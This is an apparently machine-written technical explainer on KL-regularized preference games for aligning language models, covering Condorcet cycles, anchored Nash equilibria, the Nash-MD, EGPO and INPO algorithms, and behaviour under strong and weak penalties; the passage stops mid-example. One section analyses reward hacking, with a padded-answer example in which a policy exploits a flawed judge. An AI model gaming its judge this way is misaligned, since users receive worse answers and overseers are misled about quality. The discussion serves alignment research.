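# KL-regularized preference games and anchoring to a reference policy

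## What is a preference game, and why tie it to a reference policy?

A preference game trains a language model by comparing answers rather than scoring each one on its own. Two versions of the model answer the same prompt, and a judge estimates which answer people would prefer. The goal is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. In practice, training also penalizes both models for drifting from a fixed starting model, called the reference policy. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, so researchers call this a KL-regularized preference game. The penalty matters for safety because the judge is a trained model and makes mistakes. A model trained hard against a faulty judge may end up giving answers that the judge prefers but people don't.

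A prompt x is the text a user gives the model, and a response y is the text the model returns. A policy π assigns a probability to every possible response for each prompt, and training changes those probabilities. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed starting model, usually one that developers have trained to imitate good example answers.

### The usual pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on human judgments. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to two groups that independently proposed, in 2011, to learn behavior from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The version for language models, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, begins with annotators who see two responses to a prompt and pick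 the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a single number. To connect those numbers with the annotators' choices they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The expression y ≻ y' means that a person prefers y to y'. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. Fitting means choosing r so that the recorded choices become as likely as possible. Finally, developers train the policy to maximize

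E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. (Halpern and colleagues write this weight as 1/β, so a large β in their survey means a weak penalty.)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero only when the two policies agree. If every response the new policy produces is ten times more likely than under the reference, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Because the average is over the new policy's own responses, the penalty is large when that policy often produces text the reference would almost never produce, but small when it only stops using some of the reference's responses.

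Without a restraint like this, training can go wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and fluent reasoning with badly wrong answers among the symptoms, and reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

A scalar reward puts all responses on one line, from worst to best. Human preferences in the aggregate need not fit on a line, even when each person's do. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses:

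| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
| Person 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| Person 3 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. A reward that matched these majorities would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible. A Bradley–Terry model fit to evenly sampled comparisons would give all three responses the same reward, since each has the same average win rate. It would then predict a 50% win rate for every pair, although the majority's choice in each pair actually wins 67% of the time.

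A general preference model avoids the problem by taking both responses as input. Its output, P̂(y ≻ y'), is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates P*(y ≻ y'), the true frequency with which people prefer y to y'. The only built-in constraint is that P̂(y ≻ y') and P̂(y' ≻ y) add up to 1. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose the preferred response from a pair, then fine-tuning it on human choices.

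In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also proved that, when at least three annotators rank responses at random according to fixed popularity weights, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But a language model can produce an astronomical number of responses, so a cycle somewhere among them is little evidence of a cycle among the few good answers a trained policy would be choosing between. Cycles also occur in the judgments of language models, which matters for any pipeline whose judge began as a prompted language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes these cycles to a mixture of several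 orderings, each consistent on its own, much like those of the three people above.

### The game and its value

We compare two policies by drawing a response from each and averaging the judge's preferences between them over prompts and draws. This average, P̂(π ≻ π'), is the win rate of π against π' under P̂. In the preference game, one player chooses π and the other chooses π'. The first player's payoff is P̂(π ≻ π') and the second's is P̂(π' ≻ π). The game is constant-sum because the payoffs always add up to 1, and symmetric because swapping the players changes nothing.

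A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Munos and colleagues look for the policy π with the best worst case, meaning the highest minimum of P̂(π ≻ π') over all policies π'. When both players use this policy, they are in equilibrium.

The value of the game, meaning the highest payoff a player can guarantee, is 1/2. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent can always copy it, and a policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy does guarantee 1/2.

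In the three-person example, a policy that always answers y₁ loses two thirds of the time to one that always answers y₃. A policy that picks each response with probability one third wins with probability exactly 1/2 against any policy. Munos and colleagues analyze a close variant with three groups of people of nearly equal size. In this variant, a policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward with no penalty puts all its probability on one response, and switches to a different response when one group goes from slightly smaller than the others to slightly larger. The equilibrium policy keeps the probability of each response near one third and changes smoothly with the group sizes.

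The idea is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues point out that, for a fixed prompt and a finite set of responses, the equilibrium is known in voting theory as a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on that response, so it can mix several responses only when there is no such winner.

### Charging both players for leaving the reference

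The anchored game changes the first player's payoff to

P̂(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π'‖π_ref).

The penalty strength τ sets how much win rate is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose τ is 0.02 and the opponent stays at the reference policy. A policy 5 nats away that wins 65% of comparisons scores 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55. A policy 10 nats away that wins 70% scores 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, the same as the reference policy scores against itself.

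The last term has a plus sign, but it penalizes the second player for drifting from the reference policy, because that player receives 1 minus the whole expression. The first player can't control this penalty, so it doesn't directly affect what the first player should do. Each player in effect maximizes its own win rate minus its own penalty.

Applying the KL penalty to both players keeps the game symmetric with value 1/2, so developers can train a single policy against itself instead of maintaining two. It also makes the solution unique. Because the KL divergence is strictly convex, the penalty for a mixture of two different policies is always smaller than the average of their separate penalties, and Munos and colleagues proved that exactly one equilibrium exists. This anchored equilibrium, π_τ, tilts the reference policy toward responses with high win rates. Finally, penalizing both players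 discourages the opponent from moving far from the reference. If only the first player were penalized, the second could freely choose responses far from the reference, where the judge may be least reliable, and the first player would have to learn to beat them.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for anchoring to a reference policy. The preference model may be more accurate on responses that the reference policy tends to produce, for instance because that policy generated the comparison data. Developers may also need to keep the new policy close to one they already know is safe.

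The accuracy motive is a claim about estimation error. With limited data, a preference model's accuracy on a response depends on how many comparisons involved similar responses. The motive is therefore strong when the comparisons came from π_ref or a similar policy, and weaker when they came from other models. Munos and colleagues stress that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model recovers P* wherever the data include comparisons, whichever policy produced them. The safety motive doesn't depend on the preference model, but it does require evidence that the reference is safe and some reason to think that a small *average* divergence preserves whatever made it safe.

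Neither motive is backed by a theorem. As Kaufmann and colleagues observe, Munos and colleagues assume a known preference model. For a given P̂, they prove that the equilibrium exists and show how fast an algorithm reaches it. They don't show how far π_τ can go wrong when P̂ differs from P*.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same payoff outside text to train diffusion models. These models generate data such as images by removing noise step by step.

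### An older idea: quantal response

The mathematics of the anchored game comes from economists' models of imperfect players. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, studied players who choose better options more often but not always, and who expect the same of everyone else. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, a player picks each option with probability proportional to e^(payoff/α), where α measures how noisy the choices are. As α goes to zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

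Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, treat the same equilibrium as the solution of a game in which both players receive a bonus for entropy (randomness). Up to a constant, this bonus equals a KL penalty for leaving the uniform policy, which picks every option equally often. Their results also cover penalties for leaving a non-uniform policy, which they call a magnet. This generalization is necessary for text because a uniform policy over strings of words would produce gibberish.

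Researchers working on game-playing agents had already tried a more useful anchor. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) penalized distance from a policy that imitates human players. With one setting of the penalty, the resulting policy predicted human moves in the board game Diplomacy as accurately as the imitation policy did and played much better. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) built on this method, and each player again sought reward while staying close to a fixed anchor. The anchored preference game is a small step from there. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) identify the game's unique solution as a quantal response equilibrium.

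McKelvey and Palfrey used the noise in the formula to describe how people fall short of perfect play, whereas in preference training, developers impose the corresponding term on purpose to keep the trained policy close to the reference policy.

### Two meanings of "exploit"

Game theorists and alignment researchers both worry about exploitation, and they mean different things by it.

*Student of Games* (2021) defines a strategy's exploitability as how much it loses, on average, against a best response, relative to a Nash equilibrium. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) estimates this in large games by training an opponent to beat the agent being tested. The policy that always answers y₁ is exploitable because y₃ beats it two thirds of the time. An unanchored equilibrium is not exploitable. Anchoring gives up some of this protection. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that training toward a fixed,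 uniform magnet ends at a quantal response equilibrium, whose exploitability never reaches zero.

In alignment research, the policy exploits the judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes reward hacking as optimization toward responses that have high predicted reward but not correspondingly high true utility. The counterpart in a preference game is preference-model exploitation, where the win rate rises under the learned preference model P̂ but not under the true preferences P*.

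Suppose people are indifferent between a concise answer and a padded version of it, but the judge gives the padded version a 70% chance of winning. A policy that switches from concise to padded answers raises its win rate against concise answers by 20 percentage points under P̂ and by nothing under P*. If these are the only two responses, always padding is also the unanchored equilibrium. No opponent can beat this policy more than half the time, even though its whole advantage comes from the judge's error. Self-play can't reveal the error either, because any policy scores exactly 1/2 against itself under both P̂ and P*. To detect the error, people must compare the policy's answers with those of a different policy, such as the reference policy.

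Switching from a reward model to a pairwise preference model cannot be counted on to prevent reward hacking. Munos and colleagues mention the potential to avoid reward hacking as an advantage of optimizing preferences directly, but later work is less hopeful. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concedes that a general preference model can itself be miscalibrated on qualities its training data did not cover. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) argues that such models can be *more* prone to hacking than scalar rewards. Its toy example has K responses, n annotations for each pair, and true preferences that follow a scalar reward. A reward model pools the K − 1 comparisons that involve each response, whereas an unrestricted preference model learns each pair from its own n annotations, and the bound on its worst error is larger by a factor of order √K. The example compares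 upper bounds in a setting that suits reward models, so it shows only that the more flexible model can be less accurate.

The question for anchoring therefore concerns the judge, P̂, rather than the opponent: does a penalty of τ per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy limit how much win rate a policy can gain from P̂'s errors?

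## What does the anchored equilibrium look like, and how is it computed?

Whether the penalty limits exploitation of the judge depends on the penalized game's equilibrium policy. That policy gives more weight than the reference does to responses with high win rates under P̂ against the equilibrium policy itself.

### From a best response to a fixed point

Suppose the opponent's policy π' stays fixed, and write P̂(y ≻ π') for the average of P̂(y ≻ y') over responses y' drawn from π'. The first player then chooses π to maximize

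E[P̂(y ≻ π')] − τ KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

This is the RLHF objective from the previous section, with the win rate against π' as the reward and τ as the weight. To solve it, define a candidate policy

π°(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P̂(y ≻ π')/τ) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives P̂(y ≻ π') = τ log(π°(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference policy cancels and we are left with

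τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π°).

The player can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when π = π°. So π° is the only best response, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly τ KL(π‖π°). *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) bases its analysis of learning from a fixed dataset on this identity.

In equilibrium each policy is a best response to the other, and Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, proved that the two players use the same policy. Replacing both π° and π' with π_τ gives

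π_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P̂(y ≻ π_τ)/τ),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1." The RLHF solution has the same shape:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Under both formulas, a response that the reference never produces keeps probability zero. The exponent in the RLHF formula contains the reward r, which developers fix before they train the policy, so the formula gives the optimal policy directly. In the game, the exponent contains the response's win rate instead. That depends on what the opponent plays, so π_τ appears on both sides of the formula.

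With only two responses this makes no difference, because the gap between their win rates is P̂(y ≻ y') − 1/2 against any policy that mixes them. In the earlier example, where the judge gives a padded answer a 70% chance of beating a concise one, the gap is 0.2. If the reference policy produces both equally often and τ is 0.1, the odds of a padded answer become e^(0.2/0.1) = e², or about 7.4 to 1.

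With three responses the opponent starts to matter. Take the cycle from the previous section, in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each two thirds of the time. Let τ be 0.1, and let the reference policy strongly favor y₁:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Best response to the reference | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Anchored equilibrium | 63% | 7% | 30% |

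The reference mostly plays y₁, so y₃ does well against it and y₂ does badly. But y₂ beats y₃, so it recovers some probability once the opponent plays y₃ more often. RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward fit to evenly sampled comparisons would give all three responses the same reward, so it would return the reference policy unchanged for any β.

The two solutions can also differ when preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses A, B and C whose Bradley–Terry rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9. Suppose a policy can use B freely but must produce A twice as often as C. Mixing A and C earns an average reward of 0.73, more than the 0.69 that B earns, yet B beats that mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. This happens because a very high reward on a few responses can raise the average a lot but cannot raise their win rate above 100%. A KL penalty can act as a soft version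 of such a constraint. Ye and colleagues note that the difference would disappear if the payoff were the log-odds of winning instead of the win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds are r(y) − r(y'), so the opponent's choice adds only a constant and the game splits into two ordinary RLHF problems.

### Why there is one solution, and what no rival can do

Apply the shortfall identity to an opponent who plays π_τ. The best response is π_τ itself, which scores 1/2, so any policy π scores exactly

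1/2 − τ KL(π‖π_τ).

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) proves this as a lemma, and uniqueness follows from it. A second equilibrium policy would have to score at least 1/2 against every opponent, including π_τ, but every policy other than π_τ scores less than 1/2 against π_τ. Without the penalty, the game can have more than one equilibrium. If the judge is indifferent between the two best responses, for example, every mixture of them is an equilibrium. With the penalty, two responses with equal win rates keep the ratio they had under the reference.

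Writing out the penalties in that score gives the win rate of any rival against the equilibrium policy:

P̂(π ≻ π_τ) = 1/2 + τ [KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_τ‖π_ref)] − τ KL(π‖π_τ).

The last term can only lower the win rate, so no policy with an equal or smaller KL divergence from the reference beats π_τ under P̂. A policy with a larger divergence can beat it, but its win rate exceeds one half by at most τ times the extra KL. With τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their main comparison, a policy whose KL divergence is 10 nats larger wins at most 58% of the time.

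In the cycle above, the equilibrium π_τ is 0.15 nats from the reference, while a policy that always answers y₃ is 2.30 nats from the reference. That policy's win rate against π_τ can therefore be at most 71%. Its actual win rate is lower, at 59%, because it also differs a good deal from π_τ.

All of this holds under P̂, whether or not the judge is right. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out what the guarantee is worth when the judge's win rates are accurate. In their model each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry rule, where a number b sets how sharply choices follow utility. They prove that the equilibrium's average utility across users is at least a fraction

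(2/b) · (1 − e^(−b))/(1 + e^(−b))

of the best that any policy with no larger KL can achieve. If a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, b is about 4.6 and the fraction is about 43%. For RLHF they construct cases in which the loss grows exponentially with b. Those cases need comparison data drawn from a distribution very unlike the reference policy, and the authors leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

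### A penalty is a budget in disguise

Developers could instead set a hard limit κ on the KL divergence and let both players use any policy within it. Gölz and colleagues proved that the two versions have the same solutions. (They put the penalty on the margin 2P̂ − 1, so their weight equals 2τ, and they use the letter τ for the budget.)

An equilibrium π_τ of the penalized game is also an equilibrium of the game with a KL limit of κ = KL(π_τ‖π_ref), because no policy within that limit beats π_τ, which makes it a best response to itself. Conversely, at an equilibrium of the limited game, each player maximizes its win rate subject to one KL constraint. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the achievable win rate would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. Replacing the limit with a KL penalty whose coefficient is that multiplier leaves the same policy optimal. The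 same argument works for RLHF.

The budget equivalent to a given penalty τ can't be determined from τ alone, because the same τ leads to a small divergence when the judge is nearly indifferent and a larger one when it has strong preferences. Gölz and colleagues treat one prompt at a time, but training uses a single τ for all prompts. This is equivalent to a budget on the *average* divergence, so the policy may stay close to the reference on most prompts and move far away on a few.

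### Nash-MD

One way to solve the fixed-point equation is to start with the reference policy, compute the best response to it, then compute the best response to that, and so on. In the cycle example, this converges when τ = 0.1 but can fail when τ is smaller. If the reference gives all three responses equal probability, the equilibrium does too, but when τ is below about 0.096, a policy that starts slightly away from the equilibrium spirals further away. Each best response overshoots because it is computed as if the opponent's policy will stay fixed.

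Smaller steps fix this. Mirror descent improves a policy a little at a time, using the KL divergence from a starting point to limit each step. Munos and colleagues built the Nash-MD algorithm on it. They analyze a tabular version, which stores a separate probability for every response. Each iteration, with step size η, has two parts.

The algorithm first blends the current policy π_t with the reference:

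m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. It then improves on the mixture by playing against it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η P̂(y ≻ m_t)).

The mixture thus serves both as the starting point of the step and as the opponent. Munos and colleagues show that every iteration satisfies

KL(π_τ‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ‖π_t) + 2η².

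The factor 1 − ητ comes from the pull toward the reference, and 2η² is the error from the finite step size. The game does not increase the distance, because π_τ scores at least 1/2 against every opponent, including the mixture.

With a constant step size, the bound stops improving at 2η/τ, so the steps have to shrink. Munos and colleagues choose η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)). In the first iteration ητ equals 1, which makes the mixture identical to the reference and the new policy a full best response to it. Later mixtures lie closer and closer to the current policy. After T iterations,

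KL(π_τ‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

A small τ weakens the pull toward the equilibrium in each step. It also requires smaller steps, because the error 2η² must stay well below that pull. The bound guarantees a distance of 0.01 nats from the equilibrium only after about 80,000 iterations at τ = 0.1 and 12.5 million at τ = 0.008. Munos and colleagues trained their language models for 10,000 steps, at which point the bound for τ = 0.008 is still 12.5 nats. This is a worst-case bound for the tabular algorithm, so real convergence may be much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a training run of that length gets near π_τ.

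### Playing against the current policy

Plain online mirror descent starts each step from the same mixture but plays against the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η P̂(y ≻ π_t)).

This is self-play in the usual sense. Its advantage over Nash-MD is that the update leaves π_t unchanged if it already equals π_τ. Nash-MD with a constant step size would move slightly away from π_τ, because its opponent is a little closer to the reference than π_τ is.

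The traditional objection to self-play is that the policies may circle the equilibrium, so only their average converges. Averaging is impractical for language models because developers would have to store and run every past version. Munos and colleagues did not expect the last policy of pure self-play to converge. However, they cite one proof that it does converge under this same update, at a speed that depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy.

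Newer results are more favorable. Zhang, Chen and Jiang prove that the last policy of a self-play method converges in the penalized game, with an optimization error that shrinks like 1/√T. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) obtains the same rate for games with several moves. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a mirror-descent method that closes a constant fraction of the remaining distance at every step if the step size suits the preferences.

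The cycle example shows why the step size matters. With an even reference and τ = 0.01, small deviations from the equilibrium die out under plain mirror descent if η is below about 2.1, whereas a full best response corresponds to η = 100. The game rotates the policy around the equilibrium while the penalty pulls it inward, and the deviation shrinks only if each rotation is small.

Extragradient methods reduce the circling by looking ahead. EGPO, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, takes an ordinary mirror-descent step to get a provisional policy. It then goes back to π_t and repeats the step with the provisional policy as the opponent. They prove that

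KL(π_τ‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T · KL(π_τ‖π_0)

when the algorithm can compute win rates exactly. The distance then falls by a constant factor per iteration, though a small τ still slows it. If the win rates are noisy estimates, the bound levels off at a value proportional to the noise variance divided by τ.

The theorem requires the step size η to be at most 1/(τ + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. For text, |Y| is so large that the steps would be uselessly small. The restriction looks like an artifact of the proof, which uses |Y| to bound a term that could also be bounded by the largest win rate, which is at most 1.

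### From tables to language models

No one can store a probability for every possible text, so practical versions adjust a network's parameters instead. In the version of Nash-MD that Munos and colleagues ran, the current policy produces y, an opponent produces y', and the update raises or lowers the log-probability of y in proportion to

P̂(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The reference policy appears here in both the penalty and the opponent, which is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, with weight w on the reference (β in Munos et al.). Setting w = 0 gives self-play, and setting w = 1 trains a best response to the reference.

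In the tabular theory, the reference's mixing weight, ητ, shrinks to zero, so the opponent ends up as the current policy. The practical version holds the weight constant at w, so a run that converges fully reaches a best response to the mixture of the current policy and the reference, which generally differs from π_τ for any w above zero. Computing this mixture exactly for whole responses would require a sum over all possible texts, so Munos and colleagues approximate it by mixing probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which produces a somewhat different policy.

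EGPO and INPO use the reference policy only in the KL penalty. For EGPO, Zhou and colleagues rewrite each update as a single gradient step on a squared loss over pairs of responses. The two are exactly equivalent only if the pairs are drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Most of those would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sample from the current policy with extra randomness instead.

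INPO, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, introduced, is plain mirror descent in a form that avoids estimating P̂(y ≻ π_t) for each response. Comparing two responses removes the unknown normalizing constant from the update. In the notation used here, the next policy π must satisfy

log(π(y)/π(y')) − ητ log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) − (1 − ητ) log(π_t(y)/π_t(y')) = η [P̂(y ≻ π_t) − P̂(y' ≻ π_t)].

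The algorithm samples pairs of responses from π_t and has the judge pick a winner in each. It then takes the winner as y and the loser as y', and fits the left side to the constant η/2 by least squares. A constant target works because both responses come from π_t, so each one serves as a random opponent for the other. Averaged over many pairs, the least-squares loss has the same minimizer as one that uses the true win rates.

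Zhang, Yu and colleagues repeat the cycle three times in their experiments and keep the final policy, but their theorem covers the average of all the policies. The theorem also assumes that log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) stays within a fixed bound throughout training. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption and that enforcing it isn't straightforward.

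## What happens when the penalty is very strong or very weak?

The equation for π_τ generally has no closed-form solution, but the solution is simple to describe at the extremes of τ. When τ is very large, π_τ stays very close to the reference policy. As τ shrinks toward zero, π_τ approaches an equilibrium of the same game without the penalty.

### A strong penalty

Start from the equilibrium condition

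π_τ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P̂(y ≻ π_τ)/τ) / Z.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a large τ makes the exponent small for every response, and π_τ differs from π_ref only by terms of order 1/τ. This allows two simplifications, each with an error of order 1/τ². The first replaces P̂(y ≻ π_τ) with P̂(y ≻ π_ref), and the second replaces exp(t) with 1 + t. The constant Z then equals 1 + 1/(2τ), because the reference policy wins exactly half the time against itself. Dividing by Z gives

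π_τ(y) ≈ π_ref(y) · [1 + (P̂(y ≻ π_ref) − 1/2)/τ].

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) derives an equivalent expansion for a group of models that train against one another's answers. The game studied here is the case with one model.

The unknown policy has dropped out of the right-hand side. RLHF with the reward r(y) = P̂(y ≻ π_ref) and β = τ has the same approximation, so to first order the game is a scalar-reward problem. Cycles stop mattering because the opponent is effectively fixed, and win rates against a fixed opponent are ordinary numbers that put all responses in order. (Some methods, such as IPO, maximize the win rate against a fixed policy on purpose, at any penalty strength.)

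Voting theorists call a response's average win rate against a fixed distribution its Borda score. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry reward model also ranks responses by Borda score if it has unlimited data and can give each response any reward. Here the fixed distribution is the one that supplied the comparisons. So if the comparisons came from the reference policy, RLHF and the strongly anchored game favor responses in the same order and differ only in how much they favor each one.

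When τ is large, the expansion also gives the policy's win rate against the reference as about 1/2 + V/τ and its KL divergence from the reference as about V/(2τ²). Here V is the variance of P̂(y ≻ π_ref) over responses drawn from the reference, which is at most 1/4. At τ = 10, the win rate is at most about 52.5%. As τ goes to infinity, the policy converges to the reference. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) derives the same limit for KL-penalized games with several moves.

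An imperfect judge does little damage when the penalty τ is strong. Under the true preferences P*, the policy's win rate against the reference is about 1/2 + C/τ, where C is the covariance, over reference responses, between the judge's win rates and the true ones. This win rate exceeds 1/2 whenever C is positive, and a large error by the judge on a very rare response hardly changes C. Developers could estimate C by sampling responses from the reference and asking people to compare them.

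However, the approximation requires τ to be large compared with the differences in win rate. The experiments by Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008, which is far from the strong-penalty limit, since a difference of 10 percentage points multiplies the odds between two responses by e^12.5, or about 270,000.

### A weak penalty

The previous section gave the win rate of any policy π against the anchored equilibrium:

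P̂(π ≻ π_τ) = 1/2 + τ [KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_τ‖π_ref)] − τ KL(π‖π_τ).

Now let π be an unanchored equilibrium π̄. No policy beats π̄ under P̂, so the left side is at least 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 and dividing by τ gives

KL(π_τ‖π_ref) + KL(π̄‖π_τ) ≤ KL(π̄‖π_ref).

This holds for every τ above zero if the reference policy gives nonzero probability to every response that π̄ can produce. Language models normally give every string nonzero probability, so this condition is easy to meet. The right side can still be very large, however.

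Neither term on the left can be negative, so the anchored policy is never farther from the reference than the nearest unanchored equilibrium, however small τ is. A similar argument shows that a smaller τ never brings the policy closer to the reference. If we write the formula above for two penalty strengths, each time with the other equilibrium as the rival, and add the two equations, the win rates sum to 1. The combined equation can then hold only if the policy with the smaller τ has at least as large a KL divergence from the reference.

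As τ goes to zero, π_τ tends to the unanchored equilibrium nearest the reference. A rival policy π has a win rate of at most 1/2 + τ KL(π‖π_ref) against π_τ, so with a finite set of responses every rival's advantage goes to zero. The limit must then be an unanchored equilibrium, and by the inequality it is at least as close to the reference as any other. The nearest equilibrium is unique because a mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and a mixture of two equally distant ones would be closer to the reference than either.

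*Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves that, for entropy penalties, the penalty weight bounds the difference between the penalized and original equilibria. Algorithm designers use results like this to justify solving the easier, penalized game instead of the original.

As the penalty approaches zero, the reference policy only breaks ties among equilibria. Suppose the judge is indifferent between responses A and B and prefers each of them to everything else. If the reference produces A 3% of the time and B 1% of the time, the limiting policy produces A 75% of the time and B 25%. How the reference distributes the other 96% among the remaining responses has no effect. If the game without the penalty has only one equilibrium, the reference doesn't affect the limit, as long as it can produce the responses that equilibrium uses.

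### One cycle from end to end

Take three responses where y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with certainty, and a reference policy that produces them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. Solving the equilibrium condition numerically gives:

| Penalty strength τ | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| 10 | 80.4% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 0.0001 |
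| 1 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 7.3% | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 46.2% | 16.2% | 37.5% | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 34.1% | 31.5% | 34.4% | 0.61 |
| Limit as τ → 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.61 |

Response y₁ wins 55% of the time against the reference policy, y₂ wins 12.5% and y₃ wins 82.5%. At τ = 10, the first-order formula gives 0.8 × (1 + 0.05/10) = 0.804 for y₁, and it matches the exact policy to three decimals for all three responses. At τ = 0.1, the formula fails, giving y₂ a negative probability.

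The policy's first movement away from the reference is partly in the wrong direction. The final equilibrium has less y₁ and more y₂ than the reference, but a strong penalty produces more y₁ and less y₂, because y₁ does slightly better than average against the reference. As in the earlier cycle, y₂ recovers only once y₃ has become common. A developer who lowers τ gradually therefore can't assume that each step will move the policy in the same direction as the last.

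The three responses should again get equal scalar rewards, but a finite sample of comparisons will usually put one slightly ahead. If that is y₃, RLHF with a vanishing penalty puts all its probability on y₃ and ends log 20 = 3.0 nats from the reference, about five times as far as the game's equilibrium. If sampling noise favors y₁, RLHF ends only 0.22 nats away, closer than the equilibrium. So the game's equilibrium isn't always closer to the reference than RLHF's policy, but it is less sensitive to small errors in the estimated preferences.

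In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) compared RLHF with a self-play method in a small experiment. They asked a 2-billion-parameter language model for its favorite color and trained it on 2,048 synthetic comparisons from a population with cyclic preferences over red, green and blue. The model trained with RLHF converged on green alone, an arbitrary choice, while the model trained with self-play gave each color about a third of the time.

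### Failing to elect a majority winner

A response that beats every other response by majority is a Condorcet winner, and a method that selects it whenever one exists is Condorcet consistent. Researchers often cite this property as a reason to prefer preference games to RLHF. However, Liu and colleagues prove it for the limit where the weight of the KL penalty tends to zero, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove it for a game with no KL penalty.

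A KL penalty of any strength τ > 0 breaks Condorcet consistency. Vojnović proves that each response keeps a probability of at least π_ref(y) · e^(−1/τ), so the policy cannot put all its probability on one response unless the reference already did. The failure to reach a probability of exactly 1 is harmless in itself, since at τ = 0.008 the factor e^(−1/τ) is about 10⁻⁵⁴.

Worse, a stronger penalty can make the wrong response the most likely one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use an example in which two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue, while the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each other color 60% of the time. But red loses only narrowly to blue and beats green every time. Against a reference that picks each color equally often, red wins 63% of comparisons and blue 57%, so a strongly anchored policy favors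 red.

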